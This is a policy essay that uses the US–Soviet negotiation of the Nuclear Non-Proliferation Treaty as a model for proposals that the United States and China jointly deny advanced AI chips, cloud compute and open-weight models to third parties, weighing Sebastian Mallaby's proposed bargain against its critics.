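# US–Soviet nonproliferation as a model for joint US–Chinese denial of AI compute to third parties

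## The proposal and the terms it uses

Joint denial is an arrangement in which two rival powers each withhold a technology from third parties, by agreement or in parallel, while continuing to compete with each other. A third party is any state or group other than those two powers. The best-known case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which the United States and the Soviet Union wrote in the 1960s during their own arms race. It opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Several proposals of 2025 and 2026 would have the United States and China do something similar with compute, the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models.

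Sebastian Mallaby, who writes on international economics, proposed this kind of cooperation in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast debate, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He argued that Washington could have told Beijing that both countries were going to have powerful AI and should jointly control its spread. Other countries could still get AI, provided they did not build on dangerous models that anyone can download and alter. He thought the two governments would be enough because nearly every other country depends on American chips and data centres, and only China has any hope of building a complete AI industry of its own, so a customer refused by both would have no other supplier. His guest, Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology controls in the Biden White House, answered that managing the technology jointly with China would be far riskier than keeping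 a large American lead.

The proposals often combine joint denial with a mutual cap, a limit that the two powers accept on their own AI training or compute. Either policy could be adopted without the other. For example, Washington and Beijing could race without any limit and still both refuse to sell chips to North Korea. But a cap gives them a motive for denial, because a third country that kept building while they stayed at the cap would eventually catch up.

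### The nuclear bargain

The NPT provides for firm denial but only weak restraint between the powers. The treaty's text, in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five undertake not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states make them. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to exchange it as fully as possible, though they may export nuclear material and the equipment for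 making it to non-weapon states only under safeguards. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race, but the treaty sets no ceiling on weapons and no deadline.

China's history with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty complicates the analogy. As McGuire pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations debate, Beijing did not join until 1992. For more than twenty years, the treaty recognised China as a nuclear power but did not bind it.

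### Compute and who supplies it

Compute comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Companies use the largest installations to train frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that governments that want to control AI start with compute because it is physical and passes through a narrow, specialised supply chain, whereas know-how spreads easily.

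The chain begins with design, where American firms dominate. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia accounts for more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with their own chips. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, has a small but growing share. An estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts Huawei's output of AI compute in 2026 at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. That figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips, which AI processors need.

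Stanford HAI found that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates (manufactures) almost every leading AI chip. TSMC buys its machines from a few toolmakers. ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan build most of the other advanced equipment. As McGuire described, no factory can make an advanced chip without some American technology, so the United States claims authority over the chip even when a foreign firm designed it and a foreign factory made it. The first Trump administration used that authority against Huawei in 2020, and in 2022 the Biden administration used it to bar sales of the most advanced AI chips to all of China.

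China is trying to build its own chip supply chain, and CNAS put the capital of the country's state semiconductor fund at close to $100 billion. According to McGuire, Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips, but many of the chips fail, and China lacks the tools to make up for the failures by producing more.

Finished chips go into data centres, most of which are American. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The performance of AI chip clusters is a better measure for AI than a raw count of data centres. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States had about three-quarters of the world total in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent. Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, though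 the estimate misses some owners. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data to put the Chinese share at about 11 per cent, measured by electrical power.

A company can also use chips it does not own. Through cloud rental, it pays for time at a data centre in another country and sends its work there over a network. Chinese firms do this on a large scale in Southeast Asia, so ownership figures understate the compute available to them. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

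### Chips, rented access and trained models

To deny a country AI could therefore mean any of three things, and the proposals tend to slide from one to another.

Denying chips means blocking their sale or stopping them at the border. The United States already does this through export licences. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a legal briefing on the newest rules, says that before November 2026 the United States required licences for advanced chips going to about forty countries, and to companies headquartered in China and certain other states wherever those companies operated. Smugglers get around the licences, and Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips entering China illegally through Malaysia.

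Denying cloud access means controlling who may use chips that stay where they are. American law barely restricted this until late 2026. McGuire said in the Council on Foreign Relations debate that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's or Amazon's machines. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to narrow this gap. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will offer more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in a list of restricted countries. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The same rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences for the chips themselves, because Commerce thought the risk of diversion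 there was higher than normal. Officials still restrict the rental of computing power through hardware controls, since the licence applies to the sale or transfer of the chip.

Denying access to trained models is a different task from denying chips or rented compute. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, but the result is a file. If the developer keeps that file on its own servers and lets customers query the model, it can cut off anyone who misuses the service. Mallaby gave the example of a cyberattack in Mexico, after which Anthropic and OpenAI shut the attackers out of their models. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters for free, so a user can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back. A developer can also acquire some of a stronger model's capability through distillation, by putting large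 numbers of questions to that model and training its own on the answers. This transfer involves no export of chips or rental of data-centre machines.

China's concession would depend on what the two countries agreed to deny to others. A Chinese promise not to export advanced AI chips would be a small concession at present, since Chinese AI companies complain that they are short of compute themselves. But McGuire said the best open models in the world came from China, so an agreement to stop releasing them would mainly restrict Chinese companies.

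### States and non-state groups

The recipients are also of two kinds, states and non-state groups. A state that wants its own frontier AI needs chips in quantities large enough for an exporter to notice. The agreement that Washington announced with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, for example, provided for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to CNAS. A terrorist cell or criminal gang has no use for that many chips and instead needs a model that someone else has trained. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, one of a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, Chan notes that a few hundred dollars buys access to models that outperform almost all human programmers. He recommends common safety rules for models, so that attackers cannot pick the laxer country's product, along with shared information about misuse and an emergency line between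 the two governments, none of which restricts chip sales.

The NPT deals almost entirely with states. Its ban on transferring weapons covers "any recipient whatsoever", which would include a terrorist group, but only states renounce weapons and accept inspectors under it. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors who replied to Chan, doubts that the distinction between state and non-state actors holds for AI at all, because private companies, researchers and individual developers stand between state regulation and non-state use. He supports cooperation between the US and China, but wants it to build up other countries' capacity and warns against "technological exclusion".

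That warning bears on the phrase "rogue actors", which some of the proposals use for hostile or sanctioned states and for terrorist or criminal groups. The NPT was meant to keep the bomb from every country outside the five, including allies. A policy against rogue actors would be much narrower, but it requires a list of them, and the current American list shows how far apart the two governments start. The November rule puts China in the same group of restricted countries as Russia, Iran and North Korea. To deny compute jointly, Washington would have to accept China as a partner in controlling access, though its own rules now shut China out.

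### What the analogy pairs with what

Most of the comparison depends on a few correspondences. The fissile material in the first row is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. Enrichment plants produce the highly enriched uranium.

| Nuclear arrangement | Proposed AI counterpart | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Advanced AI chips | The scarce physical input |
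| Enrichment plants | Chip factories and their lithography machines | The few facilities that produce the input |
| IAEA safeguards | Chip tracking, by inventories, shipment records or location signals from the chip | Detecting diversion |
| Reactors and fuel for peaceful use | AI services, or compute below the frontier | What other countries receive for holding back |
| Moscow | Beijing | The rival that could otherwise supply those whom Washington refuses |

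The pairings describe the proponents' view, but how closely chips resemble uranium is one of the points in dispute.

### Four positions and six points of dispute

Mallaby proposes that the United States persuade China to accept a bargain. He argues that Beijing would join because it also has reason to fear a terrorist with a bioweapon. Other proposals rely on threats. They start from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that great powers deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, and add a joint effort to keep chips from rogue actors.

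Others want the United States to stay ahead and to deny compute jointly with its allies. CNAS wants to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying smaller amounts of compute to partners elsewhere. The AI company Anthropic is also in this group. Its *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. The last group rejects any arrangement run by two powers, regardless of what sustains it.

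These positions differ on six points, four of which concern how great powers have behaved in the past. The first is why rivals have restrained third parties, and whether the restraint worked. The second is how a rival behaves when it works alongside its competitor as a fellow supplier, as Moscow did with Western nuclear exporters from the 1970s. The third is whether great powers make exceptions for their friends, since an arrangement that exempts each side's clients may deny very little. The fourth is China's record on the UN sanctions against North Korea and Iran, which it voted for and then had to enforce.

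The fifth point is technical: whether a country that cannot get the chips really goes without the capability.

Washington and Beijing have already reached two understandings on AI, both about their dealings with each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two leaders agreed at their September 2026 summit on a channel for AI-related incidents and a further dialogue. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A mutual cap looks even more distant, since Trump told reporters after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

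## How Washington and Moscow wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1961–1970

The idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came from Ireland, which put it before the United Nations in 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents on the negotiations. On 4 December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that called for such a treaty. Countries with nuclear weapons would promise not to hand over control of them or pass on the information needed to make them. Countries without them would promise not to make or acquire them. These promises became the core of the final treaty, but Washington and Moscow needed five more years to agree on how to word them.

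Part of the difficulty was that both governments had been tempted to help friendly countries get nuclear weapons. *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva, 2025) says that each began the nuclear age with a policy of not sharing its weapons, and that both policies weakened around 1960. The Soviet Union had promised to help China acquire the bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how that arrangement started to collapse in June 1959 and how Moscow never delivered the sample weapon it had promised. It also describes an American proposal of September 1961 to help India test a device before China could. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, refused, arguing that helping one country "would start us down a jungle path from which I see no exit".

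### The soundings about China's bomb

American officials were concerned about China from the start of these talks. President Kennedy raised its nuclear program with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at their Vienna summit in June 1961, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of negotiating a nuclear test ban with Moscow was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. The next day Averell Harriman, his ambassador-at-large, suggested a trade with Moscow, which feared a nuclear-armed West Germany as much as Washington feared a nuclear-armed China. The two governments could reach an understanding on both countries and, if China would not stop, jointly threaten to destroy its nuclear facilities.

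In April 1963, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported on ways to force China to sign a test ban. Their list included propaganda, sabotage, blockade, air attack and a tactical nuclear strike. They thought open force was unrealistic and doubted that Moscow would take part, but they wrote that Soviet cooperation could decide whether China gave way quickly or the conflict escalated.

Over lunch on 17 May 1963, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, raised the idea of joint action against China's nuclear program with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin would not discuss China and complained instead about the Multilateral Force (MLF), an American plan for a NATO-controlled nuclear missile fleet in which West Germany would have a share. The Pentagon official Arthur Barber then drew up a sequence of joint measures that started with the Soviets trying to persuade Beijing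 and ended with American and Soviet aircraft bombing Chinese installations. He expected Moscow to refuse unless Washington dropped the MLF or changed it substantially. Kennedy raised the possibility of dropping it at a cabinet meeting, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

When Harriman flew to Moscow in July to conclude the Limited Test Ban Treaty, Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear program himself or accept American action. Khrushchev agreed to neither, playing down his quarrel with Beijing and saying that China would behave with more restraint once it had the bomb. Burr and Richelson add that he could hardly discuss attacking a fellow communist state when a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just been in Moscow for a bitter round of ideological talks.

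How serious Kennedy was is still debatable. Bundy claimed in 1988 that the White House discussions had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". That is hard to accept in full, because the documents Burr and Richelson assembled include contingency planning for air attacks and discussions with Taiwan's government about commando raids. *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, adds evidence that officials considered working with Moscow to arrange a supposedly accidental bombing. This evidence does not show that a strike was close, and it gives no sign that the Soviet leadership wanted one.

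Moscow was willing to sign a treaty that isolated China, its former ally, though it would not help to coerce China by force. In August 1962 it had responded favourably to American proposals for a non-proliferation agreement, which Rusk saw as partly directed at China, and Beijing had protested bitterly. In October 1963 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy that an agreement would make China's political situation "more difficult and delicate".

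China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The bomb used highly enriched uranium, which surprised American analysts, who had expected plutonium. By then President Johnson was running for election and wanted no confrontation. A State Department study had also concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, and Johnson tacitly decided to accept it.

### The Gilpatric report

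China's test turned attention to the countries that might follow it, above all India and Japan. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which ran the American side of the treaty talks, had already warned of a world with ten and then perhaps twenty nuclear states. Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to decide how hard the United States should try to prevent this spread. Some officials still thought a friendly country with a bomb might be useful against China.

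The committee rejected that view in its report of 21 January 1965. Its members agreed unanimously that the United States should oppose the spread of nuclear weapons to any more countries, friendly or hostile. They recommended a non-proliferation treaty and more pressure on individual governments. They doubted that other countries would forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely while the two superpowers continued their arms race, so they also wanted limits on American and Soviet weapons. Johnson kept the report secret. His government's first draft treaty, in August 1965, contained no such limits and still allowed a nuclear force shared among NATO members.

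### The Multilateral Force and West Germany

West Germany had no nuclear weapons and relied on American ones, and Washington worried that Bonn might eventually want its own. The Multilateral Force (MLF), a jointly owned NATO fleet, was meant to let German officials take part in nuclear decisions without giving them a weapon they could fire alone. Twenty years after the German invasion, Moscow saw the fleet as a first step towards a German bomb. Soviet negotiators therefore wanted a treaty that banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to alliances as well as to single countries.

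By 1965 the fleet had few supporters left in Europe, but some American diplomats still wanted to keep the option open. The best account of how the two sides resolved the dispute over it is *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, by Roland Timerbaev (1999), a member of the Soviet negotiating team. It draws on archives from both countries, though Timerbaev was also defending his delegation's work.

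In July 1966, Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, showed his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, a draft that banned transfers of nuclear weapons to any non-nuclear government. His instructions were to present it as a personal idea that committed nobody. The draft deliberately left out transfers to a "group" of governments, and if Roshchin asked why, Fisher was to say only that he wanted simple wording. Roshchin noticed the omission and said that the text could not serve as a basis for negotiation.

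William Foster, who headed ACDA, told Rusk on 30 August that no treaty was possible without closing that gap. He also thought the United States could close it without giving up much militarily. NATO members could still consult about nuclear strategy. American warheads could stay in Europe under the "two-key" system, in which the host country operated the missile or aircraft but needed American consent to use the weapon. Washington would lose the option of a force whose members jointly owned the warheads, which Foster by then considered unrealistic.

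Rusk and Gromyko settled the outline in New York on 22 and 24 September. The treaty would forbid transfers to groups of states but leave existing alliance arrangements alone. A joint working group then met in Foster's room at the Waldorf-Astoria and soon drafted a text banning transfers made "individually or collectively" with other members of an alliance. Johnson rejected the text at Camp David at the start of October. He had no intention of giving Germany a bomb, but he would not sign wording that seemed to disown NATO, and he told Rusk to keep working for a treaty without putting the alliance at risk.

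The two delegations resolved the dispute by no longer naming alliances. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, had suggested banning transfers "to any recipient whatsoever". This covered a NATO fleet as completely as the Soviet wording had, but avoided publicly rebuking West Germany. In early December 1966 the delegations agreed on Articles I and II, which went into the final treaty unchanged.

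Washington gave up the Multilateral Force and any later version of it that would give non-nuclear allies control of warheads. In turn, Moscow dropped the explicit ban on transfers to alliances, and with it any hope of using the treaty to remove American weapons from West Germany. It also let stand an American interpretation that a united Europe could inherit the British or French arsenal if it became a single state, though Roshchin told Foster that the Soviet Union was not bound by this reading. Timerbaev explains that Moscow thought such a state unrealistic.

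He judges that the Americans moved further. He is probably right about the text of the two articles, since Washington had to drop the MLF, which it had urged on its allies. But the MLF was already failing, and the Soviets accepted the two-key system, so NATO kept most of what it used. Moscow accepted that system because it wanted the same freedom to station nuclear weapons in Eastern Europe.

A change of government in Bonn also helped. Willy Brandt, who became foreign minister in December 1966, told the American ambassador within days that Germany did not want to possess nuclear weapons. His coalition partners were less willing, and the next year of negotiation dealt largely with their objections.

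### Two identical drafts

The main forum for the treaty was the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired it, and the other members came from NATO, the Soviet bloc and a group of eight non-aligned countries. In practice the two chairmen negotiated in private, consulted their allies, and then brought the result to everyone else. They did this while American forces were fighting North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming.

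On 24 August 1967 the two chairmen submitted separate but identical drafts, complete except for one article. Timerbaev says that Moscow was not ready to put its name to an "American-Soviet" treaty while parts of it were unsettled. The two governments first presented a joint text at the end of May 1968.

Article III, on inspection, was still missing. In its 1965 draft, the United States had only asked members to cooperate with inspectors, and the Soviet draft of that year had no inspection clause. By late 1966 both governments wanted compulsory safeguards for all non-nuclear members, and the dispute was over who would carry them out.

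Moscow insisted that the IAEA carry out the inspections. Six Western European countries, including West Germany, already inspected one another through their own organisation, Euratom, and did not want outsiders in their plants. France's chief adviser on atomic energy had complained in 1964 that IAEA inspectors could come from any country, even Russia. The Soviets answered that Euratom amounted to America's allies inspecting themselves. Many American officials privately agreed. One warned that if Western Europe could inspect itself, the Soviet bloc and the Arab states would demand the same.

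In March 1967 Washington proposed giving Euratom up to three years to reach an arrangement with the IAEA, after which the agency's safeguards would apply automatically. Bonn rejected this, although Brandt was prepared to accept it. That summer Timerbaev discussed the problem with the American lawyer George Bunn and two colleagues on an outing by mountain railway above Montreux. He suggested what became the solution, which was to let countries make their agreements with the IAEA either singly or together with other states. Euratom could then sign as a group and keep its own inspectors, while the agency verified their work. The Soviet delegation had found a precedent in the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone.

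To get the wording past their superiors, the delegations sent it to Washington as the "Roshchin plan" and to Moscow as the "Foster plan". The ploy nearly failed when the American ambassador discussed the text with Gromyko and each man attributed it to the other side. NATO members then demanded changes, and the United States offered a revised version on 2 November. Yuli Vorontsov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, told American officials in December that leaders in Moscow regarded the revision as an ultimatum. Moscow still accepted it in mid-January 1968, and both governments submitted the full treaty on 18 January.

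The Soviet Union got IAEA verification of West German plants, and in exchange it accepted that Euratom would remain an intermediary between the agency and those plants. Article III of the treaty does not require the nuclear powers to accept inspections. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had reported in 1966 that Moscow would probably accept compulsory safeguards if none applied on Soviet territory.

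Documents in the National Security Archive collection show how American officials explained Moscow's decision to give way. They thought that the Soviet leadership had first wanted a treaty against West Germany and had since come to worry about proliferation more widely, partly because of China's tests and the 1967 war in the Middle East. Soviet papers suggest that the wider worry was older. Timerbaev reports that the Soviet Foreign Ministry warned in September 1966 that ten countries might soon start to make nuclear weapons. West Germany was the most alarming, but the list also included India, Japan, Israel and Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally. Historians still disagree about how much each motive mattered. Leopoldo Nuti, as summarised by Maddux (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, gives most weight to West Germany and to the growing equality of the two arsenals.

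### What the other countries obtained

Under the August 1967 draft, non-nuclear countries would give up the bomb in return for very little. The draft mentioned disarmament only in general terms in the preamble. Mexico, speaking for many non-aligned governments, proposed a separate article on disarmament, which became Article VI. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr 2018) traces the demand to a fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". American and Soviet negotiators supported the Mexican proposals because they needed the votes.

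Washington and Moscow limited the treaty's disarmament article to a duty to negotiate, so that it would not constrain them. Vikram Sarabhai, who led India's atomic energy commission, told an American official in April 1968 that his support would require an actual freeze on the superpowers' nuclear forces and stronger protection for countries facing a nuclear threat. Neither superpower would agree to this, and India did not join the treaty.

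Article IV, on sharing peaceful nuclear technology, was the economic part of the exchange. Under the January 1968 draft, printed in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Mission Geneva telegram 2290*, members that could would also help develop that technology, especially in non-nuclear countries. Article V promised non-nuclear countries the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for excavation. The nuclear powers would keep the explosives, because negotiators found no technical difference between such a device and a bomb.

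Many governments also asked who would protect them once they had renounced nuclear weapons. Foster offered a promise that the United States would not use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear member unless that country was taking part in an attack supported by a nuclear power. Vorontsov told Bunn in February 1968 that Moscow could not make the same promise, because it would rule out a Soviet nuclear strike on West Germany, where American nuclear weapons were stationed. Washington would not accept a version that excluded allies that hosted such weapons, so the two governments made no joint pledge.

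The substitute was Security Council Resolution 255, adopted on 19 June 1968. The Council recognised that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear country, or the threat of one, would require its nuclear-armed permanent members to act immediately. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each declared that they would seek such action. But the resolution created no new duty to defend anyone, and any of the three could still veto a response. France, India and Pakistan abstained.

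### Signature, delay and the first limits on arsenals

A week before that resolution, on 12 June, the General Assembly had endorsed the treaty with 95 votes in favour. American officials had prepared for the vote by trying to isolate countries close to building a bomb, such as India, from the much larger number with no prospect of building one. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than fifty other states signed the treaty on 1 July 1968.

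Johnson announced the same day that Washington and Moscow would open talks on limiting their own missiles and missile defences. He had pressed for such limits in June 1967, when he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. The two made progress on the non-proliferation treaty, but Kosygin would not agree to restrict missile defences. Johnson now hoped to travel to the Soviet Union and begin the talks himself.

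Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968. Johnson called off a visit to the Soviet Union that he had been about to announce, and the Senate put off its vote on the treaty. Richard Nixon, elected president that November, asked the Senate to take the treaty up again, and it consented in March 1969. The invasion had delayed American ratification by several months but had not ended US–Soviet cooperation on the treaty. The treaty came into force on 5 March 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it.

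The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened only in November 1969 and produced their first agreements, SALT I, in May 1972. One restricted missile defences, and the other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Until then the Soviet Union had kept building missiles by the hundred, and the United States had begun fitting some of its missiles with several warheads each. Earlier agreements, including the 1963 ban on tests above ground, restricted where the two powers could test or station weapons but did not limit the size of their arsenals.

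Washington and Moscow therefore signed a treaty to keep the bomb from others about four years before they signed any mutual cap on their own arsenals, and while they were still adding to them. An AI agreement that began with a cap on the two leading powers would have to settle first what the nuclear powers left until later. The weakness of the nuclear sequence, which Gilpatric's committee had pointed out in 1965, was that non-nuclear countries accepted a promise of future limits instead of actual ones.

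### China outside the treaty

China took no part in negotiating the treaty. Taiwan's government held the Chinese seat at the United Nations until 1971, and Beijing was not on the Geneva committee. The treaty could no longer keep China from getting the bomb, but Washington and Moscow hoped it would stop China's neighbours from building their own, and both understood that it would isolate Beijing.

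Before Gromyko went to New York in September 1966, the Soviet foreign ministry advised that China would use the treaty as proof that Moscow was colluding with the Americans, but concluded that the treaty was still worth it. As predicted, China denounced the treaty in 1968 as a fraud meant to protect the two superpowers' nuclear monopoly. It refused to join until March 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

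## The case for a bargain with Beijing

Supporters of a negotiated deal want Washington to offer Beijing something in return for help in keeping dangerous AI from everyone else, but they disagree about what to offer. Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening American controls on chip sales to China. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns advanced AI could wipe out humanity, would have both countries cap their own AI training and then hold everyone else to the same limit. Other writers propose joint work on safety, without looser chip controls or a cap on training.

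### Mallaby's trade

Mallaby told The Wire China in May 2026 that he had defended the chip controls in a January 2023 essay, when it seemed plausible that they would keep China from frontier AI. By 2026 he thought Chinese companies were only about six months behind. In an April 2026 New York Times op-ed, he argued that the controls had failed and that the US and Chinese governments should negotiate over AI as Washington and Moscow had over nuclear weapons.

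He thinks Washington faced a choice in 2022 between treating a powerful China as the main danger and worrying more about AI reaching terrorists, criminals and rogue states. In his debate with Chris McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said it had to choose, because China would not help America police anyone else while America was cutting off its supply of chips. During the Cold War, in his account, deterrence managed the superpowers' rivalry while a separate non-proliferation regime dealt with the spread of weapons. He wants the same division for AI.

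Mallaby sees open-weight models as the main leak. An American ban on them would achieve little if people could download a Chinese model instead. His example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company says can beat humans at some hacking tasks. If someone released an open-weight equivalent, he told The Wire China, "we're in trouble".

Under his deal, each government would review new models before release, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would permit powerful open-weight ones. Other countries could have AI on the same condition. He would not lift the chip controls in advance, but he said that loosening them would be "a trade worth considering" if Beijing asked for it in return for agreeing.

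McGuire replied that rivals can cooperate on safety without arming each other. American officials quietly talked to Moscow about permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, while the two countries opposed each other on most other things. Washington did give up the Multilateral Force to get Soviet agreement to the NPT, but that added nothing to the Soviet arsenal, whereas selling chips to China would make its AI stronger.

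### What Beijing would give up

Mallaby's evidence that Beijing might accept a bargain is thin, as he admits. He spent eight days in China and had about thirty conversations, in which people raised AI safety before he did. His Chinese translator warned him that this was an elite discussion and that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating AI development. Mallaby's stronger argument is that a bargain would serve Beijing's interests, since a government that controls its internet so closely would not want powerful hacking tools circulating at home. The head of one Chinese AI company also told him that the company might not be able to keep its models open for much longer.

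China also gains a good deal from open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's open-model policy as a response to the shortage of chips. Developers around the world improve the models for free, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to software they can inspect. Banks, ministries and the armed forces can run the models offline on secret data. Open models also win China influence abroad. Singapore's national AI program built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, and in July 2026, 29 countries joined a new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai whose main attraction was access to models.

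Some Chinese experts nevertheless want limits. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a three-level scheme. Developers would only have to register basic open models, frontier models would face a security review and export controls, and companies would generally not release models that bear on national security. China's commerce ministry has also discussed with leading Chinese companies restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Reuters reporting cited in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca 2026).

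None of this is law yet. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, published the full weights of its advanced Kimi K3 model on 27 July. Earlier that month, Xi Jinping had called for China to "encourage open source and openness", according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). An engineer at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, since hardly anyone has the computing power to run them at a threatening scale.

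If Beijing does keep its most dangerous models at home, Washington might get much of what Mallaby wants without offering anything in return. When The Wire China's interviewer put this to him, he answered that an agreement would still be needed to set common standards, and to stop China from restricting a model at home while letting foreigners have it, perhaps because the model would disrupt Western networks. The Chinese proposals point instead towards keeping the strongest models inside the country. That makes Mallaby's fear look less urgent, though without an agreement Beijing could drop the rule whenever it chose.

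### Whether Washington could take the chips back

The obvious objection to the trade is that Washington could not undo its side. A chip works for years after delivery, and nobody can retrieve what a Chinese company has learned by training models on it. Beijing, however, could quickly break its promise by letting a company upload a file.

Washington could reduce the risk by selling chips in instalments. A ban on open releases is easy to monitor because any breach is public, and the United States could cancel the next shipment if a forbidden Chinese model appeared. But monitoring releases would not catch a secret transfer of model weights to a client state, and a single public release might do the damage before Washington could react.

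Another option is to rent computing power to Chinese companies while keeping the machines under American control. McGuire acknowledged in their debate that a cloud provider could shut a customer off at any time, whereas stopping chip exports would take a few years to have its full effect. He also conceded that identifying Chinese customers who used front companies would be complicated.

But an offer that Washington can withdraw may not interest Beijing. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than any the Biden administration had allowed. After his May 2026 meeting with Xi, Trump said that China had bought none "because they chose not to". Brookings' *Ball game's over* explains that Chinese regulators no longer regard American chip companies as reliable partners and would stop Chinese firms from returning to them. Chinese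 AI developers, who are short of compute, may well disagree.

If Brookings is right, Beijing might care more about the machines that make chips than about the chips themselves. Selling the machines would be harder to reverse than selling chips, because China could use them to build the independent supply it wants. Washington would then have to choose between offering chips, which would have little appeal, and offering the machines, which it could not take back.

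Mallaby replies in *The AI Trilemma* that a stronger China would be less dangerous than his critics assume, and that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might even be stabilising. He draws support from nuclear history, where the United States dropped both atomic bombs in 1945, when no other country had any. He also argues that Washington would give up little, because the controls have not stopped China from building good models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly points to DeepSeek's success despite limited compute. But the controls' limited effect also gives Beijing less reason to offer much in return.

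Reassurance would be a smaller concession than hardware. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends that the United States try to convince Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Chinese government. Washington could withdraw this assurance at any time, which is probably why Beijing would be slow to believe it.

### Cooperation without a trade

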